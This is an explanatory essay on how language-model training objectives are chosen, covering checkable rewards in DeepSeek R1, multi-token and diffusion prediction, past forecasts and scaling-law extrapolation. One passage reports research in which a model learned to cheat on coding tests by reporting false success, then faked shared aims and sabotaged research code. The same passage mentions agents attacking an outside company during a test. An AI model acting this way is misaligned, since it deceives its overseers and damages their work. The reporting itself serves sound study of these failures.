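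Ranzato and colleagues found in 2015 that a network with random parameters almost never produced output worth rewarding. Pretraining had largely solved this problem by 2025. DeepSeek-V3-Base already correctly answered 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. Guo and colleagues point out that its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for the reward to select.

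After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero got 77.9% right on its first attempt. Taking the most common result among 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%. Both are well above the average human contestant's score. The answers also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Training didn't directly reward length or these habits, but longer reasoning more often led to the right result.

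### Finding the decisive step, and the price

A reward for the whole answer can give weight to a decisive token without anyone identifying it. If 16 solutions are identical except that 8 have a minus sign where the other 8 have a plus, and only the minus is correct, the right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The updates for the shared text cancel, so only the update for the sign remains. Log loss on a correct solution would have given the sign the same weight as each of the hundreds of other tokens.

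The same applies to the earlier example of a 1,000-token program that a single error breaks. The slightly more accurate model has almost the same log loss as the other model but earns more than twice the average reward.

Real answers differ in many places, so a single comparison also rewards irrelevant phrases that happened to appear in the right answers. It takes many comparisons to separate the decisive steps from the irrelevant phrases, because a verdict of right or wrong carries so little information. On average, it provides at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and about a third of a bit when the model succeeds once in 16 attempts.

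An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gives the model at most 0.0001 bits per token to learn from. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, and each provides roughly 3 bits once the model has learned the easy patterns. Pretraining thus provides about 30,000 times as much information per token processed, and processing a token takes a similar amount of computation in both cases. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million.

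These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more valuable than others. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty web comment, whereas knowing whether a solution works is nearly always useful. R1-Zero's results show that a little information of the right kind can greatly improve a model that has already learned a lot.

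The low information rate may instead show up as a lack of breadth, with large gains on the skills that developers chose to reward and smaller ones elsewhere. DeepSeek's results give some evidence of this. To make a more useful model than R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues went back to the pretrained model and trained it in four stages:

| | AIME mathematics | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
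|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Then checkable rewards for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Then fine-tuning on broader examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Then mixed rewards, including reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Adding checkable rewards in the second stage raised the mathematics score by 15 points, left the instruction-following score unchanged and slightly lowered the score on open-ended requests. Some of the benefit spread beyond mathematics, since the score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, rose from 74.1 to 83.8 in the same stage. The score on open-ended requests improved greatly only when DeepSeek added rewards for those as well.

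### What models learned that nobody asked for

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, because the reward depended only on the result and the format. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. The final model still reasoned too long about some simple questions. Its performance also consistently fell when the prompt included worked examples, which had helped GPT-3.

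Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a language model trained against one for a long time tends to exploit its errors. For the same reason, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They consider this kind of training an unsolved problem for writing and other tasks that lack a reliable test.

A program can sometimes pass even an automatic coding test without doing the task, by ending early and reporting success. In November 2025, Anthropic reported teaching a pretrained model about such tricks and then training it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also started to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research code. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary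 conversations, but the bad behaviour persisted when it worked on tasks as an agent.

The misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, although the model still cheated. It earned its reward in the same way in both cases, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Choosing a reward in advance is therefore harder, because its side effects also depend on how the task is presented. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside company during a test seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

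### A path that next-token training cannot find

Checkable rewards don't change pretraining, so they don't address the objections to next-token prediction. One common objection is that errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of an error on each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, regard this as a problem with how a trained model generates text, which checking and backtracking might solve. They looked instead for a task on which training itself fails.

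In their task, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths from point 4:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model reads the nine links in random order (9–1, 10–6, 8–2 and so on), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. It has to write the path between them, 4, 8, 2, 7. The path is easy to find backwards from the goal, because the only link into 7 comes from 2, and the only link into 2 comes from 8.

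During training, the model sees the correct path up to the token it has to predict. To predict 2, it only has to find the link that starts with 8, and to predict 7, the link that starts with 2. This shortcut requires no planning, but it doesn't work for the first step, where the model has to choose between 8, 9 and 5. The only general way to make that choice correctly is to trace the path back from the goal.

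Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut makes this harder to learn, because once the model can predict 2 and 7 by looking up links, those tokens no longer teach it anything about tracing paths. It has to learn the whole backward trace from the first step alone, where a trace with a single mistake is no better than a guess. If the trace takes four operations and the model has ten candidates for each, only one of the 10,000 combinations lowers the loss. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the search time grows exponentially with the number of operations.

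The researchers trained Transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a network with a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted their training examples perfectly. On new examples of the same size, they did no better than choosing a path at random, which is right half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. Given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, wherever it led, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut. Models trained to write the path backwards did far better, and even those trained from scratch could solve the task.

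Extra weight on the decisive token would not fix this failure, though it resembles other cases where log loss gives such a token too little weight. Frydenlund trained models to predict only the first step, which is the same as giving every other token a weight of zero, and they still failed. They failed because they had no way to learn the steps in between, not because the easy tokens dominated the loss. Selective losses therefore have a limit that the argument about rare tokens does not account for, since weighting an important token more heavily does not help a model that has no way to learn how to predict it.

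Frydenlund also showed that the failure depends on how the task is written. When the links of each path were kept together and in order, and the question came before them, ordinary next-token training succeeded in all 11 runs, with two to five paths. Putting the question first did not help if the links were shuffled. So next-token prediction can teach this task, but only when the text makes the paths easier to find.

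Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that stories pose a similar problem. A novelist may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, while a model can predict the resolution from the preceding text. Models trained to reason can get around the path-finding problem by writing the path backwards before giving the answer, which makes every token easy to predict. Checkable rewards would encourage this as long as the model sometimes tries it.

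### Predicting several tokens at once

Another remedy is to hide the correct path during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced it with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict every step from the links alone. This task was usually too hard for the models, but they learned it on some easier graphs. In one such case, a model learned the end of the path first and worked backwards.

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) presents a milder version for general pretraining. The main part of the network processes the text as usual, then several output layers each predict a different future token. After "Thank you for", four output layers are trained to predict "inviting", "me", "to" and "your". The training program adds up their log losses. After training, the first output layer can generate text alone, but using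 the others to propose tokens in advance can make generation up to three times as fast.

In the path example, the model must now predict both 8 and 2 after seeing only 4, so it can't use the shortcut for that prediction of 2. The choice of path affects two terms in the loss instead of one. More generally, tokens that determine what follows them count more in the loss, without anyone having to label them. The method also adds some noise, because tokens further ahead are harder to predict.

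Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on computer code with either next-token or multi-token prediction, at sizes from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, and compared models of equal size. The largest multi-token model solved 12% more problems than the next-token model on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, which are both sets of programming problems. The smallest models did worse with multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues think is probably why researchers had overlooked it.

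The benefit of predicting several tokens at once grew with model size but shrank with more training data. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of code, predicting four tokens raised the share of MBPP problems solved on the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8%. With a trillion tokens, the gain was smaller, from 40.7% to 43.1%, and the gain on HumanEval disappeared. On school mathematics problems, models trained on ordinary text did better with two-token prediction after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion. On multiple-choice tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four slightly lowered scores. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that such tests are poor measures of how well a model writes, but that doesn't explain the reversal on mathematics.

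Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, suggest that small models are poor at handling the relationships among several tokens at once, especially early in training. They trained models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens. Four-token prediction raised the log loss on the next token from 1.08 to 1.19 bits per byte of text in the smaller model and from 1.03 to 1.12 in the larger one.

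Starting with four tokens and gradually reducing to one removed more than half of this penalty, but the models still predicted slightly worse than those trained only on the next token. Starting with one token and building up to four helped less, but kept nearly all of the increase in writing speed. When the models predicted bytes instead of tokens, starting with four and ending with one gave slightly better predictions than ordinary training. A byte contains much less information than a token, so this result supports the explanation that small models can't handle too much at once.

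Multi-token prediction has nonetheless reached widely used models. DeepSeek used a version of it to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also cites Alibaba's Qwen-3 as an example.

### Summaries of what comes next

Mahajan and colleagues object that the useful information may lie far beyond the next few tokens, and that adding an output layer for every future token is impractical. They keep next-token prediction and add a single output that predicts a summary of the text to come. In the simpler version, the summary is an unordered list of the words that will appear. A small model trained this way solved the path-finding task perfectly when there were two paths, at both path lengths tested. Training the model to predict the next two tokens failed, and the results were worse on longer paths.

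A list of words also includes many that nobody could have predicted. In the second version, a separate model reads text from right to left and learns to predict each preceding word. Its internal vector at each position summarizes everything that follows, and the main model is trained to match this vector. The vector mostly contains information that helps to predict the current word, so it leaves out much of the noise.

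Mahajan and colleagues tested this version with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts on the other tests:

| | Next token | Next two tokens | Next token and learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
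| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The summary clearly helped on science questions and programming. On harder mathematics, the gain was smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and next-token prediction did slightly better on school mathematics. The method roughly doubled the computation, because the backward model was as large as the main one. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because developers now have a greater shortage of data than of computation. They did not test whether a next-token model given twice the computation would have done equally well.

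Future-summary prediction, which is still experimental, did worse than DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction on most tests in models with 3 billion parameters, but better on most in models with 8 billion.

### Filling in a blank page

Diffusion language models are trained without the left-to-right order. For each training passage, the program hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and the program divides their total log loss by the share hidden. For the ten words in "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", this multiplies the loss on each hidden word by five if a fifth of the words are hidden, and by about 1.1 if nine tenths are.

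This is close to BERT's masked-word prediction, but BERT always hid 15% of the tokens, so it never learned to write from nothing. A diffusion model starts with a blank passage and fills it in over several rounds, often adding more than one token per round. The average weighted loss is an upper bound on the ordinary log loss of the whole text, so this is still a form of maximum likelihood training, with a different order of prediction. In the path-finding task, such a model could start by filling in the point before the goal.

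In February 2025, Chinese researchers published LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They reported that it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size on a range of standard tests. The start-up Inception released a commercial diffusion model, Mercury, the same year, advertising mainly its speed. Diffusion models have therefore moved closer to practical use than future-summary prediction has, but the best-known language models still generate text from left to right.

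### Reasoning about the next word

Checkable rewards need questions with known answers, which are scarce, while ordinary text supplies a known next token at every position. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore turned next-token prediction into a reasoning problem. The model reads the start of a passage, writes its reasoning and guesses how the text continues. It does this eight times for each opening, and each guess gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.

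Log loss favours accurate probabilities, but this reward is highest on average when a model always guesses the most likely continuation. The trained model may therefore no longer represent the alternatives accurately.

The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They trained it further on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, skipping tokens that a smaller model could easily predict. On the hardest tokens, the trained model predicted 23.75% correctly, compared with 20.43% for the original model when it predicted directly. The original model got only 1.41% right when it had to reason first. Much of the training may therefore have gone into learning this unusual task.

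The trained model also did better on other tests. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 68.9 to 71.1, and it scored 56.3% on a set of 200 reasoning questions, compared with 51.2% for the original model. After ordinary next-token training on the same text, the original model's score on those questions fell to 10.7%. That drop is probably stronger evidence that such training easily damages a reasoning model than that the new objective is a good one.

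Despite its name, the method has not replaced pretraining. In the main experiment, the model was trained on roughly 256,000 token positions and generated eight pieces of reasoning for each, which could run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on about 58 million times as many token positions.

*RLP* (2025) raises two objections to this work. A reward of 1 or 0 gives little information, and starting with a model that already reasons well makes it unclear whether the method would help an ordinary pretrained one. RLP instead rewards a piece of reasoning by how much it improves the prediction:

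reward = log P(next token | text and reasoning) − log P(next token | text alone)

The reward is 1 bit if the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, and -1 bit if it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1. No reasoning can improve the prediction of a random digit in a phone number, so the average reward for such tokens is zero and the program doesn't need to filter them out. This avoids the main weakness of focal loss and MiLe loss, which give the most weight to noise.

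The researchers report that RLP raised the average score of a small pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by 19% on a group of tests. A third method, in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), rewards the model for predicting a whole segment of text from either the text before it or the text on both sides. The practical problem with all these methods is that writing out reasoning takes far more computation than reading the next token. They remain experimental, whereas developers now routinely use checkable rewards after pretraining.

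### When a strong model should ignore surprises

Post-training still includes fine-tuning on example answers, and log loss isn't always the best choice there either. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared log loss with other functions of p, the probability of the correct token. The simplest alternative is to minimise −p, which raises the average probability of the correct tokens instead of their average log probability.

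Log loss pushes up the correct token's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and the alternative does so with strength p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, the strengths are similar, at 0.1 and 0.09. When p is 0.01, they are 0.99 and about 0.01. The model therefore learns most from the tokens it found least likely if it is trained with log loss, but almost nothing from them if it is trained with the alternative.

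Li and colleagues tested 8 models on 27 sets of problems in 7 subject areas. The alternative to log loss did better where the model had learned a lot about the subject in pretraining, log loss did better where it had learned little, and neither was consistently ahead in between. A likely reason is that a model that has learned a subject well may give a token low probability because the example is badly written or wrong, while a model that has learned little usually does so because it still has something to learn.

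This complicates the case for giving difficult tokens more weight, since giving them less can work better in a strong model. A fine-tuning loss chosen for one pretrained model may also be wrong for its successor, even if the examples and the purpose stay the same.

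## 2006 to 2026: forecasts about objectives, and the methods for choosing one ahead of time

Several researchers backed a type of training objective years before anyone could try it on a large model. People mostly remember the forecasts that came true, which makes researchers seem better at forecasting than they were. The reasons behind the forecasts are more informative, because some people were right about an objective but wrong about how it would be used.

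### Compression, prediction and reward

In 2006, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered €50,000 in prizes for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. He reasoned that a program needs knowledge of the world to predict text well, so better compression would be progress towards AI. Compression and prediction are the same task, because arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to compress text into a file whose size is almost exactly the model's total log loss. The contest also counts the size of the program that restores the text.

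Hutter was right that a model can learn a great deal about the world by lowering its log loss on text. But his rules counted the size of the program, which excluded the models whose performance later proved it. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, 3,500 times as much as the original extract. Counting the program makes sense if the aim is the shortest description of one fixed text, but people use a pretrained model on text that was not in its training data.

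In a December 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, ranked kinds of training by how much information they supply. He estimated that reinforcement learning gives a few bits on some attempts, labelled examples give 10 to 10,000 bits each, and predicting missing parts of the data gives millions. He compared intelligence to a cake, with prediction as the cake itself, labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

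Language models fit this ranking, since most of them learn from far more text in pretraining than in any later stage. However, LeCun was mainly thinking of video, for which he recommended adversarial training, where a second network tries to tell real data from generated data. Language models turned out not to need that. Counting bits is also an incomplete guide to how useful an objective is, since Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders got a signal from every word and still learned little.

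OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 (2019) made a more specific argument for next-token prediction. If a translation task is written out as text, its objective is the same log loss, applied to only some of the tokens. A model with the lowest possible loss on all text would therefore also be as good as possible at the task. The researchers said it was unclear whether anyone could train a model far enough for this to matter. GPT-3's results resolved much of that uncertainty a year later. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, many people had expected diminishing or negative returns from such a large increase in model size, and the continued gains surprised most of them, including Branwen.

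In 2020, the T5 researchers suggested that more objectives like theirs might bring little improvement. That prediction has held up fairly well for close variants in fine-tuned models. They also suggested looking for entirely different ways to use unlabelled text, but didn't anticipate that prompting would change which objective was most useful.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues proposed that the objective of reinforcement learning, maximising reward, is enough in a rich environment to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, because each ability helps to earn reward. A squirrel that seeks food, for example, needs to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them. The four researchers acknowledged what large language models had learned, but doubted that modelling text alone would produce the full richness of language.

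Rewards did become much more important from 2024, but as a stage after pretraining. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Silver and colleagues made no claim about how much experience an agent would need. The amount of experience needed was still the main practical question for anyone choosing an objective, since reinforcement learning had failed on untrained text models in 2015.

Christiano came closer to predicting the whole training method in an online discussion with Yudkowsky in late 2021. He expected that over the next ten years, developers would train powerful systems mostly to imitate people over short stretches of work, then fine-tune them with much smaller amounts of feedback on long tasks. This is a good description of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

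He was less accurate about what the second stage could do for mathematics. In the same discussion, he gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. He had raised his estimate from 4% after looking at past papers. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores from language models trained with reinforcement learning. One event isn't enough to judge who was better calibrated, but Yudkowsky's estimate gets the better log score.

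### Whether language models refuted the doubts of 2018

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of imitation, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, made a claim that later events could test. He called it "a pretty huge ask" to have an AI imitate a person closely enough to preserve properties such as being smart and being a good person. The dispute resumed in 2022, when Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, defended the institute's earlier thinking in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They asked critics to request advance predictions before announcing that a theory had failed.

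Christiano replied in the comments that progress in language models made Yudkowsky's doubt look much worse than it had in 2018. He thought developers were on course to build inexact imitations of people that did useful work and broadly shared people's judgements about what one ought to do. He also recalled an older example of Yudkowsky's, in which a plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection. An adviser can point this out only if it knows that the music matters, and Christiano thought GPT-3 already knew enough about what people value to do so.

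Soares agreed about the grandmother but not about the rest. He wasn't sure how far language models would get, but didn't think they would reach fully automatic programming or engineering. He wrote that he would be surprised if tools like Copilot, a code-completion assistant, improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter by themselves. He admitted that he was losing a little credibility every day relative to people who had predicted each small step.

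By 2026, systems built on language models could write and debug large programs with limited help, so Soares's doubt looks wrong as a forecast about such systems. It is harder to judge as a forecast about imitation, because developers had also trained these systems by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed tests. It isn't possible to tell from the finished systems how capable training on log loss alone would have made them.

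Christiano's side of the argument has a similar difficulty. GPT-3 learned what people say about right and wrong from log loss alone, but much of later assistants' behaviour comes from human feedback. Another commenter objected that a good imitator of people would also imitate their hypocrisy, by calling lying wrong and then lying. Acting on what people value, the property Yudkowsky had doubted, is therefore stronger evidence of a successful imitation than knowing what they value.

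Christiano and Soares also disagreed about what should count as evidence. Christiano complained that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's view until it was too late. Soares complained that people look at what happened and say their theory predicted it, when they had named no particulars beforehand. Both complaints apply to most of the forecasts here:

| Date | Claim | Reason given | Outcome |
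|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Compressing text leads towards AI (Hutter) | Good prediction needs knowledge | Right about the objective, but the contest excluded large models |
| 2016 | Prediction matters most and reinforcement learning least (LeCun) | Prediction supplies more information | Right about the amount of data, but text succeeded before video |
| 2019 | Next-token prediction covers other text tasks (OpenAI) | They share an optimum | Largely right, though developers later added rewards |
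| 2020 | More objectives like T5's may bring little (Raffel and colleagues) | Variants scored about the same | Right for close variants, but prompting changed the test |
| 2021 | Reward is enough (Silver and colleagues) | Every ability helps to earn reward | Rewards became important after pretraining, not instead of it |
| 2021 | Mostly imitation, then a little feedback (Christiano) | No detailed argument | Right about the order of the stages |
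| 2022 | Language models will not reach fully automatic programming (Soares) | Engineering needs a deeper grasp of consequences | Looks doubtful, but later systems also learned from rewards |

Most of these forecasters were partly right about the type of objective, but none gave a number for how much better a model would be with one objective than with another, which an engineering team has to know.

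### What theory can rule out

Theory takes the fewest resources of the available methods, because it doesn't require training a model. It can rule out some objectives for models of any size. For example, scoring a model by the probability it gives the correct token rewards false certainty. Theory can also predict a type of failure, as when Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model will make up rare facts.

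These results are exact, but they apply only to an ideal model or under stated assumptions, and they seldom show how large an effect will be in practice. Huszár proved that scheduled sampling has the wrong optimum, but scheduled sampling still contributed to a winning system. Theory was also of little help with the main choice of 2018 to 2022, because the rival objectives all used log loss and no theorem established which predictions a model would learn the most from.

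### Small trials

The usual method is to train a small model with each candidate objective and use the one that does best for the large model. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this as commonplace. Researchers try ideas in small experiments, then extrapolate the results to larger models and more data. The paper cites GPT-4 and Google's PaLM among the models developed this way.

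A single trial at one size will mislead if the ranking changes with size. Suppose the error rate on some task is 0.60/C^0.10 with objective A and 0.80/C^0.15 with objective B, where C is the amount of computation relative to the first trial:

| Computation | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 48% | 57% |
| 100 | 38% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 28% |

B is better at full size, although A does better in all the smaller trials. A team could predict this reversal from the shrinking gap between them, but only with precise measurements. The true curves cross at about 315 times the first trial's computation. If the team ran only the two smallest trials and measured B's error in the second one 2 points too high, it would place the crossing at almost 4,000 times and choose A.

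Rankings of training objectives have changed with model size. Multi-token prediction helped only larger models and focal loss helped only smaller ones, so trials on small models alone would have misled a team about both.

DataDecide, a 2025 project led by the Allen Institute for AI, measured roughly how often this method picks the better training data. It trained models on 25 different bodies of text. For about 80% of pairs, the text that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. More elaborate extrapolations from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation. That accuracy is useful for a test that takes little compute, but the two sizes differ by less than a factor of ten, and objectives may behave differently from data.

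Objectives are also harder to compare than training data. Teams can compare two training sets by the log loss of the resulting models on a third text, but the losses for filling gaps and for predicting the next token measure different things. Teams have to compare objectives by scores on downstream tasks instead, and small models often do no better than chance on the tasks that matter most.

### Forecasting task scores from loss

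Extrapolation uses several small models to estimate a curve. For the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, researchers commonly use

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this curve, called a scaling law, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to the losses of small models. A second curve relates loss to task scores.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (late 2020), Lukas Finnveden used published results for eight sizes of GPT-3 to forecast the performance of larger models. He rescaled the scores in 11 task categories so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result, then plotted them against next-token prediction loss. Most categories improved at similar rates, but arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat at first, then rose steeply. Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and S-curves,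 and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022, and PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4's average score was on the trend, but OpenAI had reported scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than forecast on school science questions, worse on two of the other tests, and as expected on the last. Finnveden also had to rely on an outside estimate of how much computation GPT-4 had used. The result is encouraging for forecasts of the average, but it is based on very little data.

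The update also showed that the forecast depended on the scaling law used in its first stage, which converted loss into computation. Finnveden had originally used OpenAI's 2020 law. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that training smaller models on more text could reach a given loss with less computation. When Finnveden switched to the new law, the same eight data points implied faster progress. The tail of the curve was also very uncertain. His 2023 graph suggested that about ten times more computation would bring the average score to 90%, and about a thousand times more would bring it to 95%.

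Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) measured forecasting error by hiding the results of larger models and predicting them from those of smaller ones, using 36 models of 11 designs. For forecasts over a tenfold increase in computation, the average error was 6 percentage points on overall benchmark scores. More than half of the individual tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones. Forecasts also required some scores above chance, because scores at chance level give little indication of when a steep rise will begin.

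Gadre and colleagues controlled the conditions more closely by training 104 models of their own, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks with the curve

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The loss forecasts were accurate to 0.7% for a model that took 300 times as much computation as the small models behind the forecast. The average error rate was harder to predict. With about 20 times as much computation, the forecast for the largest model missed by only 0.05% of the true value. When the researchers left out the largest of the small models, the miss grew to 10.64%, so the first figure was partly luck or depended heavily on one expensive trial.

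Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose plausible endings, the forecast was off by 82% of the true error rate for models trained on one of the three datasets. If the true error rate were 30%, the forecast would be about 55% or 5%. The 17 tasks included only those on which a model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance by at least 10 points, which excluded many of the harder tests.

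A forecast through loss has two chances to go wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 70% as the loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 bits. An error of 0.7% in the loss is then enough to move the accuracy forecast by about 3 points, before any error in the second curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore skipped the loss. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they predicted accuracy Q directly from computation C:

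−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. If α is 0.3 and the rescaled accuracy is 50%, ten times as much computation raises it to 71%, and another factor of ten raises it to 84%.

They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters, and forecast scores on 12 benchmarks. These are the errors of the different methods:

| Quantity forecast | Increase in computation | Typical error |
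|---|---|---|
| Loss (Gadre and colleagues) | 300 times | 0.7% of the loss |
| Average of 17 tasks (Gadre and colleagues) | 20 times or more | 0.05% to 3.6% of the error rate |
| Single tasks (Gadre and colleagues) | About 20 times | 2% to 82% of the error rate |
| Overall benchmark score (Epoch AI) | 10 times | 6 percentage points |
| Benchmark scores through loss (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 6.4% to 6.7% of the score |
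| Benchmark scores directly (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0% of the score |

The last figure is favourable. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same direct method had an average error of 4.7%, with errors of 13.4% on one programming test and 9.7% on school mathematics. Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-stage method's errors on mistakes in the first stage that grow in the second. This is plausible, but on average their two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models slightly less well.

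None of these tests compared objectives. Gadre's and Krajewski's groups trained every model on next-token prediction, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that their exponents may depend on how the models were trained. A team could fit a separate curve for each candidate objective, but the differences between objectives would often be smaller than the forecast errors. MiLe loss, for example, improved average scores by about one point. Some errors might affect both curves equally and cancel out, which would make the difference easier to forecast than either score. It is unsafe to assume that errors will cancel when the objectives improve at different rates, which is when their ranking can change.

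Both groups also studied only pretraining. The BigScience comparison of 2022 had shown that later fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of objectives, so a team could accurately forecast scores after pretraining and still choose the wrong objective.

### Stanley and Lehman's case against planning

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the evolutionary computing researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that there is a more basic problem than inaccurate forecasts, which is that people seldom reach an ambitious aim by measuring progress towards it. The steps that lead to such an aim often don't resemble it, so someone who keeps only what looks closer to the aim will discard them. For example, early computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who first developed the tubes weren't trying to build a computer.

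Their best-known experiment evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a hard maze with dead ends near the exit. When the program kept the robots that finished closest to the exit, it solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because it kept robots that were stuck in the dead ends. When it ignored the exit and kept the robots that finished in new places, it solved the maze in 39 of 40. The researchers had designed the maze to mislead a search guided by distance to the exit, so the result is strong evidence about that maze but doesn't establish how often research problems are built the same way.

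Stanley and Lehman use "objective" for both an aim that people pursue and a number that training adjusts. The history of language models supports their argument more in the first sense. Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, Jelinek's group wanted to transcribe speech, and Mikolov wanted word vectors. None of them was trying to build a general assistant, and a funder in 1975 who supported only work that resembled one would probably not have funded trigram models.

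The later history fits Stanley and Lehman's argument less well. OpenAI set out to make models follow instructions, measured whether people preferred the results, and succeeded within a few years. DeepSeek aimed for correct answers to mathematics problems and rewarded them directly. Stanley and Lehman accept that direct pursuit works for modest aims that are one step away, but it is hard to tell in advance which aims those are. If every success is classed as a modest aim afterwards, no history could count as evidence against their argument.

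Their examples also leave out the steps that led nowhere. Skip-thought, next-sentence prediction and restoring shuffled words were all interesting ideas at the time, but none became a standard way to train large language models. The argument is a good reason for a field to try several objectives at once, but it is much less useful to a company that can afford only one large training run and must choose one objective for it.

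### Choosing an objective for generality and cost

Such a company might not need to foresee how its model will be used. It could instead choose an objective that rewards as many skills as possible and costs little to apply. Next-token prediction does both, because any ability that helps predict some part of the text lowers the loss, and nobody has to label the data.

An early choice is also less risky if later training can correct it with little compute, as it did for InstructGPT. A team that pretrains for generality can therefore put off many decisions until it knows what users want. This also answers Stanley and Lehman's objection to optimising for a distant aim, because the team is instead collecting abilities that may turn out to be useful.

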